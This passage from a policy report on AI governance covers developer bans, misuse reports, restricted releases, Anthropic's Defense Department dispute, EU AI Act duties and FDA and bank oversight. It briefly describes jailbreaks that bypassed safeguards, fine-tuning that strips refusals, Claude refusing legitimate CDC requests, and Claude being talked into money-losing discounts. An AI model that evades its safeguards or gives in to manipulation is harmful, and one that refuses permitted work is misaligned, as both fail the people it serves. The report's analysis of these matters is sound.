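The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistaken. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reversed at least 42,000, or 0.4% of the total. If the users who did not appeal had been in the right as often as those who did, the number of mistaken bans would be much higher:

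11.4 million × (42,000 ÷ 398,000) ≈ 1.2 million

This is probably too high, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but some wrongly banned users will have given up or opened another account instead. Anthropic also decides the appeals itself, so it may repeat its errors of judgement.

Monitoring gives developers knowledge that nobody else has. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into, which traditionally takes more skill. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

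The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is no longer a good guide to an attacker's skill. A state-sponsored group that Anthropic stopped in November 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers, but was far more dangerous because it had built software that let Claude carry out most of a break-in with little human help. Anthropic used these findings to design filters for its most capable models.

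The sample includes only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. Anthropic found them through automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the rise in risk ratings may partly reflect better investigation. OpenAI had drawn a milder conclusion a few months earlier. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) found that attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from it. They reported that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024.

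Both companies can miss activity that takes place elsewhere. An influence operation may use several AI models at different points in its work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out, and each developer sees only a part. WhatsApp was closer to the victims of a Cambodian scam operation, and OpenAI began investigating it only after a tip from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

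Closing an account may also leave most of an operation intact. In October 2026, OpenAI banned accounts linked to a Russian campaign that had set up a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the organisation had recruited local researchers who apparently did not know whom they worked for. They had produced much of its published material without ChatGPT and could continue to do so.

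None of these reports gives the share of misuse that goes undetected. Outsiders can estimate it by attempting misuse and counting how often they succeed. Williams and colleagues cite studies in which researchers overrode the safety controls of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind using only carefully written prompts. Those studies show that safeguards can fail, but they date from 2023 and 2024 and don't establish how often current safeguards fail.

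A useful test would also record how much skill and time each success took and whether the developer noticed. A jailbreak that takes an expert three weeks and gets the account closed on the second day is a much smaller problem than one a novice can copy from a forum.

### Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

A developer that expects its filters to miss some attacks can give access only to users it trusts. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior US officials before anyone outside the company could use the model, then gave selected organisations access for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and later gave government partners access. Anthropic has since extended the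 project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

This gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. A few hundred named organisations are also easier to supervise than millions of accounts. But Anthropic cannot see whether a member repairs the flaws it finds, or whether an employee passes them on. The arrangement also does not directly help a small hospital outside the project that depends on its software suppliers to issue patches.

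A government can also take over the decision about who gets access. In June 2026, the Trump administration declared Anthropic's most advanced models a security risk and barred all users outside the United States, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026). Anthropic stopped access to one of the models. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, so foreigners were not permanently excluded. But a European product builder that depends on a restricted American model could still lose access suddenly.

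### Open weights and the durability of safeguards

Later training can weaken the safeguards a developer has built into a model. With open weights, anyone can do this on their own computers, where the developer's filters and bans don't apply, and the developer may never find out. The usage policy becomes a licence that the developer can enforce only by suing people it can identify.

Later developers can also add capabilities cheaply. In research that Williams and colleagues cite, most of these improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools, raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore has to judge both what the model can do at release and what others could turn it into.

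If Kapoor and Narayanan are right about the gap between open and closed models, a restriction is useful for a few months at most, and for less time if a rival releases a comparable closed model sooner. The gap may differ for a particular skill such as hacking, so a developer planning a restricted release should measure that skill directly.

Developers can shorten the gap through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities. OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a coordinated attempt to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). Such a copy would run without OpenAI's filters, monitoring or terms of use. Restricting access to a strong model makes distillation harder because the copier needs many answers from it.

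For open weights, most of the useful decisions come before release:

- **Filtering the training data.** The developer removes documents on a dangerous subject, such as methods for making a pathogen more infectious, so the model never learns them. This should last longer than a trained refusal, which leaves the knowledge in place. But someone can supply the missing documents later, and legitimate researchers lose the knowledge too. Filtering suits specialised facts better than general skills, since a model that can repair software needs much of what a hacker needs.
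- **Attacking the model first.** The developer tries to strip out the safeguards and add dangerous skills, as a malicious user would, and bases the release decision on the altered model.
- **Releasing in stages.** The developer offers the model on its own servers for some months, studies the misuse and only then decides whether to publish the weights.
- **Withholding the weights.** Küspert and colleagues give the example of DeepMind's MuZero, for which the company published research papers and an incomplete version of the code, but not the model.

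### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a developer can bind a customer more powerful than itself. The department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

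Anthropic could not enforce either prohibition by technical means. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not intervene.

In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not deal with the surveillance AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act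 to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. The formal designation followed in early March, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department relied on two different laws.

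On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism and had shown no good reason to expect sabotage. On 25 September, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not over Anthropic's support for regulation.

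Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

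Even if Anthropic won completely in court, its usage terms would not bind the department. The California court treated it as undisputed that the department may choose its own suppliers, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic could therefore refuse to take part, but it could not stop the department from using another company's model for the same purposes.

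Trained refusals had more effect than the contract. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. A refusal trained into the model works even if the developer has no access to the customer's systems, but it also gives the customer a reason to distrust the product. At the hearing in May, two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's lack of trust in the vendor, could justify treating it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

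Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the supplier of a system the military depends on should not keep control over the system's lawful uses. This is a fair objection to a company making military policy, but a less convincing reason to have no limits, because the law may not yet cover what the technology makes possible. Congress could decide who sets the limits and what they are for every supplier at once, and government purchasing rules could put its decision into each contract.

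A developer with an unusually good model still has some bargaining power. In April, while the designation was in force, senior White House officials discussed Mythos with Anthropic, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency was starting to use it. The developer's bargaining power would shrink once a competitor offered a similar model on easier terms.

### Speed and private power

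Developers can change their rules much faster than legislators can. Anthropic regularly updates its usage policy and filters in response to how people use its models, while the EU's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A single change also reaches customers in every country the developer serves. No other organisation can act as quickly against fraud or hacking carried out through the developer's own servers.

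A developer can act quickly partly because it has nobody to consult. It writes the rules, decides who has broken them and hears the appeals. A product builder that loses its account may lose its business, and its customers lose a tool although they did nothing wrong. Rejected applicants are in an even weaker position, because they have no contract with the developer and cannot complain that the product builder broke the developer's terms.

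Commercial pressure affects which rules a developer enforces. OpenAI had strong business reasons to stop people copying its model. A developer has less reason to investigate a software firm that pays it well but treats applicants unfairly, because it would lose revenue and most of the benefit would go to strangers. Resisting a large customer can also be very expensive. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation might lead to cancelled contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Many companies would have accepted the department's terms.

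A legislator could preserve the speed of developers' controls and limit developers' private power by letting them write detailed rules but requiring them to account for the results. The law could require developers to publish their bans, grouped by reason, let an independent body hear appeals from businesses, and pay outside testers to measure how much misuse gets through. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires Anthropic to report on enforcement and complaints for certain features of Claude.ai. Extending these reports to the interfaces that product builders use would cover far more of the supply chain, but not the copies of models that people run themselves.

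## Placing duties on product builders

An AI lab's filters and usage terms do little to help a job applicant who has been unfairly marked down by a CV-scoring tool. The AI Act places its longest list of duties on the firm that built the tool, although most of these duties do not apply yet.

### What a product builder decides

A builder that buys in a model still makes many of the decisions that determine how the model affects people. The table compares these decisions for the CV scorer and for an AI agent that buys stock for a shop.

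| Decision | CV scorer | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which jobs it may score | Which goods it may buy |
| Data connections | CVs only, or social media profiles too | Supplier catalogues only, or the shop's bank account too |
| Action without approval | Whether it can send rejections itself | How much it can spend before someone must agree |
| Defaults | The cut-off on the day of installation | Whether it reorders automatically |
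| Warnings | A notice that scores are unreliable for career changers | An alert when a price looks unusual |
| The human's role | Whether the recruiter reads the CV before seeing the score | Who approves a purchase, and what they see first |

Defaults matter because a busy customer may never change them. If the scorer comes with a cut-off of twenty, a retailer may interview twenty people for every job even though no one there decided that twenty was right.

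The order of information on the screen can matter too. A recruiter who sees a score of 34 out of 100 before opening the CV may look for reasons to agree with it. The software firm could show the CV first and the score only after the recruiter has given an opinion. This would take longer, and customers buy the tool mainly to save time, so the firm has little commercial reason to do it without a legal duty.

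The builder of an agent has to decide which actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 100 minutes, and someone who gets a request every few minutes will probably start approving them without reading them. If the builder requires approval only for the five actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, checking takes two and a half minutes.

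A limit in ordinary software is often more reliable than an instruction to the model. Gardhouse and colleagues report that in the first version of the vending machine experiment, Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Software that rejected any price below cost would have prevented those losses, however persuasive the employees were.

### The Act's route for a high-risk system

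Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the July 2026 changes marked. Under the amended text, the software firm in the hiring example would have to take these steps:

1. Classify the system. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system for a listed use can still escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that only puts CVs into a standard format might qualify. A tool that profiles applicants never does. The firm makes this judgement itself, but must document it before selling the system.
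2. Manage the risks. The firm identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from misuse it can reasonably foresee. It must first try to remove or reduce them through design, then add controls for those that remain, and give users information and training. It repeats this throughout the system's life.
3. Check the data. Training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the firm must look for bias. To test for racial bias it may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, permits this only if other data, including artificial data, would not be enough. The firm must delete the sensitive data afterwards.
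4. Keep records. The firm writes technical documentation that shows how the system meets the requirements, and builds the system to log events automatically. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form.
5. Design for human oversight. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help that person stay aware of the tendency to trust automated results too much.
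6. Assess conformity. The firm sets up a quality management system, checks the product against the requirements and signs a declaration that it complies. For hiring tools, the firm does this check itself. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems such as facial recognition may need an outside assessor. AI in a medical device or another regulated product goes through that product's own procedure.
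7. Register the system in an EU database. A firm that exempted its system at the classification step must register too. According to the law firm Cooley, the Commission wanted to drop this requirement, but Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form.
8. Monitor the system after sale. The firm collects information on how the system performs, corrects or withdraws it if it does not comply, and reports serious incidents to a national authority. If the firm's corporate group also made the underlying model, the report generally goes to the AI Office.

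The builder of a hiring tool judges its own work at almost every step. A national authority can demand the documents, but it has to know which product to ask about. If a firm wrongly exempts its CV scorer, the database entry may be the only sign a regulator or journalist can find, so keeping registration was sensible.

Two steps depend heavily on other organisations. The firm can examine the hiring records it used for fine-tuning, but not the text used to train the laboratory's model. After sale, it may not discover that the tool underrates older applicants unless employers share their results, and some will be reluctant to share results that suggest they discriminated.

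### How a firm becomes a provider

These duties fall on the provider. An organisation that adopts another firm's system becomes a provider if it relabels the system, substantially modifies it or repurposes it for a high-risk use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

A recruitment agency that sells the CV scorer under its own brand would therefore become its provider. A retailer that added software for scoring recorded interviews would probably become one too. The Act treats a modification as substantial if the original conformity assessment did not foresee it and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. A retailer that set up a general writing assistant to rank applicants could also become a provider, because it would have given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

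The original builder then stops being the provider of that system. Under the Omnibus, it must still give the new provider the necessary documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and allow technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Under this exception, if the writing assistant's documentation clearly rules out high-risk uses, the retailer takes on all the provider's duties but has no right to the information it needs to carry them out. If the documentation is vague, the Commission's draft guidelines would tend to treat hiring as one of the assistant's purposes from the start, and the original builder would remain responsible. Builders therefore have a strong reason to exclude high-risk uses in their documentation, and a regulator should check whether their advertising and product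 design are consistent with that exclusion.

A separate test decides when a firm that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the calculation is:

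threshold = 3 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 10^25 operations

Suppose this model has 500 billion parameters. Further training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or about 3 × 10^12 operations per token.

| Modification | Tokens | Operations | Share of original | Provider of a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100,000 CVs, with three passes through them | 300 million | 9 × 10^20 | 0.003% | No |
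| Adapting the model to employment law | 100 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 1% | No |
| Extensive further training | 2 trillion | 6 × 10^24 | 20% | No, if the firm knows or can estimate the original figure |
| Very extensive further training | 4 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes |

A firm that cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute faces a stricter limit. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that the limit for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Training on 2 trillion tokens would then make the firm a provider. For other general-purpose models, the limit is a third of 10^23 operations.

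The European Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that a firm whose fine-tuning exceeds it has duties only for its own modification. The rule does not apply to the original developer, whose further training counts as work on the same model.

The computing power used to modify a model indicates whether a firm has built something close to a new model, but it is a poor guide to whether the firm has made the model more dangerous. A firm could accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on CVs, or deliberately remove them with not much more computing power, without becoming a model provider.

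### Whether to regulate firms that modify models

Williams and colleagues consider, among other options for dealing with dangerous modifications, directly regulating the firms that make them. A regulator could then act against a firm that strips out safeguards without waiting for the laboratory to do so, and careful firms would know what the law required. But such a law could cover thousands of firms, many of them small. Some might leave the market, and others might ignore the law because they thought enforcement unlikely. A firm that reaches the model only through the laboratory's interface may also be unable to find or repair the damage it has done.

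The law could instead make laboratories responsible for reducing the risks of later modification. It could require the identity checks and fine-tuning limits that some laboratories already use, tests of how modifications change a model, and safety assessments that leave a margin for later improvements.

This approach has its own gaps. A regulator might have no power over the firm that made the dangerous change. A laboratory could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the laboratory from doing. To protect themselves, laboratories might also ban useful modifications or store customers' conversations for long periods. Many possible measures would be impractical for open-weight models.

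A third option is to rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance. Liability law already requires reasonable care and can deal with dangers that no specific rule covers. But victims would struggle to prove what went wrong inside a model they cannot examine, and case law develops slowly. Governments can issue guidance quickly, and courts might use it to decide what care is reasonable, but many small firms would lack the resources to follow it.

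Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance and putting duties on laboratories wherever a law already regulates their models. They expect these duties to be necessary because later modifications could otherwise defeat the safeguards the law requires. A laboratory can prepare for some modifications before release, and regulating it does not bring thousands of other firms under the law. They would put duties directly on firms that modify models only if harm continued despite these measures.

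Even then, the duties would cover few firms. They would apply only to firms that modify a model the law already regulates. The firm must also have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards, or have other reasons to believe that the modification could create an unacceptable risk, such as an explicit warning from the laboratory. It would then have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

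Unlike the one-third rule, this test would catch firms that deliberately remove safeguards using little computing power. It would be harder to apply, because proving what a firm knew is harder than calculating how much computing power it used. It would also miss many firms that damage safeguards by accident, so laboratories would still need to warn customers which changes are risky.

Williams and colleagues found few verified cases of harm from modified models. This may be because such models cause little harm, or because incident reports leave out whether anyone had changed the model. Reports should record which model was involved and any modifications to it, or legislators will not know whether direct duties are needed.

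### The Digital Omnibus and the missing standards

Many of the high-risk duties are too general to test against. The Act does not specify, for example, how many applicants from each group make a dataset "sufficiently representative". Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details.

In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop the standards. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut in which the bodies would skip the final vote on a draft if its public consultation went well, and deal with any comments in the next version.

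Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk, and that several countries had not yet chosen their enforcement authorities.

By October 2026, the EU had one harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286. It covers quality management, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The standards bodies published it in July, but complying with a standard creates a legal presumption of conformity only after the European Commission has reviewed it and listed it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the listing to 14 October. The standard helps the software firm organise its compliance work, but it does not specify how much bias in a CV score is too much.

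The Omnibus postponed the duties for listed uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Cooley says the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, but the European Parliament's research service gives 29 May. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, was published in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

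The Omnibus also changed what builders must do:

- Most of the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- A feature that only assists users or improves performance no longer makes a product high-risk as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger health or safety.
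- The Commission can limit duties under the Act if another product law already gives equal protection. The Official Journal sets a deadline of 2 August 2027 for this, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2028.
- Firms with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits get simpler documentation and lower maximum fines.
- Builders and adopting organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They must only take measures to support staff in learning about it.

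### Whether the delay was justified

The European Parliament and Council argue that applying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems on time would have raised costs sharply. A small software firm would have had to guess what the law required, and perhaps redo the work when a standard appeared. Authorities in different countries might also have judged the same product differently. Clancy (2026) reports in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use high-risk systems for credit decisions, welcomed the extra time.

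Job applicants bear much of the harm from the delay. In the earlier invented example, checks by software firms prevented 48 units of harm a year and cost 8.4 units. A 16-month delay would save 11.2 units in costs but allow 64 units of harm. If the lack of standards had made the checks only half as effective, the delay would still allow 32 units of harm. European discrimination and data protection laws still apply during the delay, but rejected applicants can use them only if they suspect a problem.

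Products already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. Products built on language models change often, so many exemptions may be short. However, the Omnibus does not specify whether it counts as a change by the builder when the laboratory replaces the underlying model. If it doesn't, a product that scores CVs could behave quite differently and remain exempt.

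The standards may also not be ready by the new dates. The Commission originally wanted to link the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which give firms certainty and prevent an indefinite delay. But if most standards are still missing in late 2027, firms will have the same reasons to ask for another postponement. The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties begin.

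More time could still improve the standards. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's involvement in writing them could weaken the rules. In November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure the process becomes more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

A partial delay would have been better. Registration, basic logs and incident reports do not require an agreed measure of bias and could have started in 2026 for firms whose national authority was ready. Regulators would then have learned which systems were in use and how they failed before enforcing the harder duties.

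### Transparency duties already in force

The Act's main transparency duties, which the European Parliament and Council did not postpone, have applied since 2 August 2026. Builders must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Builders of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial.

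Adopting organisations also have some duties, such as labelling deepfakes. The Commission has published guidelines on the transparency rules, and a voluntary code covers how to mark AI-generated content. If the Commission finds such a code inadequate, it can set binding common rules.

These duties are much easier to check than the high-risk ones. An inspector can open a chatbot and see whether it identifies itself, or run an image through a detector. The duties also cost builders relatively little, since one change to a product covers all its users.

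Chatbot disclosure rules do little for rejected job applicants. A hiring tool that interviews candidates by chat must disclose that it is an AI system, but candidates still cannot tell whether it scores their answers fairly. If the tool only scores CVs in the background, the rule does not apply, because applicants never interact with it.

### Agents and intended purpose

The high-risk rules depend on what a builder intends its system to be used for. This works for a CV scorer, which does one job. But an agent that can operate a computer might both rank job applicants and pay invoices, and its builder may never have considered either task. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk.

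The builder of a general agent could prepare it for every listed use, which would be expensive, or exclude those uses and try to prevent them. The Commission's draft guidelines also cover complex and interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only as an "emerging" technology in a list of categories for approving outside assessors, and adds no duties for it.

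Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the difficulty goes beyond classification. The Act is designed for systems that have clear boundaries when they go on sale and whose risks stay fairly stable. But a customer can connect an agent to new tools and data at any time. Assessing a purchasing agent when it can only read catalogues reveals little about the risks it poses once it has access to the payroll.

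The Act's requirement of accuracy also fits agents poorly, because small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, the chance that it completes 100 steps without a mistake is:

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A builder could truthfully report 99% accuracy for an agent that makes at least one mistake in most of its long tasks. A more useful test would measure how often the agent completes whole tasks, how serious its mistakes are and whether anyone can reverse them.

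Human oversight of agents is difficult because customers buy an agent so that they don't have to watch it, and a person who can stop it at any time may not notice when it needs stopping. The builder therefore has to decide in advance when the agent must pause and ask a person.

The EU has already written one rule that depends less on a system's intended purpose. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers any system whose design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the builder has not put reasonable safeguards in place, so a builder cannot escape it merely by stating a different purpose.

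Legislators could apply the same approach to agents by basing duties on what an agent can do. If it can spend money, delete records, change accounts or contact strangers, the builder would have to set limits, require approval for irreversible actions, and keep logs. "Reasonable safeguards" would be as hard to define as "sufficiently representative" data, so builders would again need standards. But an inspector could check an agent's permissions without having to establish what its builder intended.

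## Learning from sector regulators

The AI Act's duties for AI in regulated products start in August 2028, but some regulators have supervised such products for years. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears medical software, bank supervisors examine the models banks use in lending, and California decides which driverless cars may use its roads.

| | Medicine | Banking | Driverless cars |
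|---|---|---|---|
| Gate before use | The FDA reviews the product | The bank validates the model itself | California issues permits; no federal agency approves the driving software |
| Later changes | New application, unless an agreed plan covers the change | The bank reviews the model again | The company updates its software but needs permission for new driving conditions |
| Data from use | Makers report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions | The bank compares predictions with results, and examiners can ask to see them | Companies report crashes |
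| Power to stop | The FDA can order a recall | Supervisors can act against the bank, but rarely against the developer | The state can restrict a permit; the federal regulator can order a recall |

The three systems act at different stages. The FDA mainly regulates product builders, while bank supervisors mainly regulate organisations that adopt AI. A driverless taxi company such as Waymo trains the model, builds the product and runs the service, so its regulators deal with only one firm.

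### How the FDA clears a device

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. By mid-2025 the FDA's public list had about 1,250 AI devices, most of them in radiology. Almost all reached the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through a review called De Novo. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

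Showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one is quicker than running a trial, and makes sense when the two are alike. But the FDA may have cleared the older device by comparing it with an even older one. It can therefore clear a new device even though no trial has shown that it, or any of the earlier devices, helps patients.

Makers often test their software on stored scans with known diagnoses. The results depend heavily on which scans they choose. Suppose a program flags 90% of scans that show a certain cancer and correctly passes 90% of those that don't (the figures are invented). If half the scans in the test show cancer, 90% of the flags will be right. In a clinic where only 1% of patients have the cancer, the figure is much lower:

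share of flags that are right = (0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%

A radiologist who gets eleven false alarms for every real cancer may start to ignore all the alarms. The FDA reviews each device for a stated use and group of patients, so it can ask for tests under conditions like those in the clinic.

### Agreeing changes in advance

A medical device maker ordinarily needs a new FDA clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works poorly for software that a company wants to retrain every few months. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device, so that the maker can carry out the planned changes without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 divides the plan into a description of the intended changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their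 benefits and risks.

For example, a company that sells software for spotting collapsed lungs might plan to retrain it on images from new X-ray machines. The protocol could require a test on 2,000 unseen scans and forbid release if the new version misses more than 5% of collapsed lungs or does worse than the old one for any age group. If the company later wanted the software to detect pneumonia as well, it would have to submit a new application because that is a new purpose.

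The AI Act similarly allows for changes anticipated in the original conformity assessment. In both systems the builder has to know in advance what will change. A builder can realistically do this for its own retraining, but not when a laboratory replaces the general-purpose model underneath the product. A medical product builder that uses such a model would have to keep one version fixed, or get the laboratory to give it notice of changes and time to test them.

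### What studies of evidence and recalls found

The FDA appears to authorise many AI devices with limited evidence. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 authorisations and found no published clinical validation for 226 of them (43%), and randomised trials for only 22. Some makers may have given the FDA data that they never published, but hospitals cannot use that data to choose between products.

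*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) tracks 950 devices after authorisation. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mostly affected products with little or no clinical evaluation. A recall here may mean a software correction and does not necessarily remove the product from hospitals.

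Early recalls are partly good news, because someone noticed the fault and the maker acted, but they also suggest that better tests before release could have caught some of the faults. Some of the other 890 devices may also be faulty, since a fault leads to a recall only if somebody recognises it. If the software and the radiologist both miss a tumour, the hospital may record an ordinary diagnostic error and never report the software. To find such cases, a regulator would need hospitals to compare the software's output with later diagnoses.

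### Health tools outside the FDA's remit

The FDA's authority over a product depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A company that sells a chatbot for general use and makes no medical claims for it usually stays outside the medical device rules, even if millions of people ask the chatbot about their symptoms. A small firm that sold the same model as a tool for diagnosing skin cancer would need FDA authorisation, even if it had only a few thousand users.

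In 2016 Congress also excluded several kinds of hospital software from the definition of a medical device. These include administrative tools, such as appointment systems, and decision support for clinicians, provided that the decision support does not analyse medical images or signals and that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision support and relaxed its approach to some tools that offer a single recommendation.

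The exclusion assumes that a busy doctor will review the reasons. The reasons can also be hard to identify when a language model produced the recommendation, because its explanation may not describe how it reached the answer.

Tools can spread widely without FDA review. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning system from the records company Epic. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital had to discover for itself that the system missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

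### How banks check models they did not build

Banks use statistical models to estimate who will repay a loan. For 15 years the main US guidance on such models was SR 11-7, a letter issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

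The new guidance keeps the central idea of "effective challenge", meaning that experts with enough skill, independence and authority should criticise a model and be able to get it changed. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model. Sound practice would involve the following steps:

1. Before first use, the bank examines the model's design, assumptions and development data, and asks whether they suit its own borrowers. If it urgently needs the model sooner, it limits the use or watches the results more closely.
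2. It compares the model's predictions with what borrowers actually did.
3. It keeps monitoring the model as its customers, products and the economy change.
4. If it wants to use the model for something new, it analyses that use separately.

The comparison with results works even if the vendor keeps its code secret. For instance, suppose the model predicts that 2% of a group of 10,000 borrowers will default, or 200 people. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be:

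√(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14

If 320 people default, the prediction is wrong by more than eight standard deviations. The bank should first check whether a recession explains the gap, since defaults are not independent in a recession. If a recession doesn't explain it, the bank should recalibrate or replace the model. However carefully it does this, the bank can't tell whether it was wrong to refuse someone, because it never learns whether that person would have repaid.

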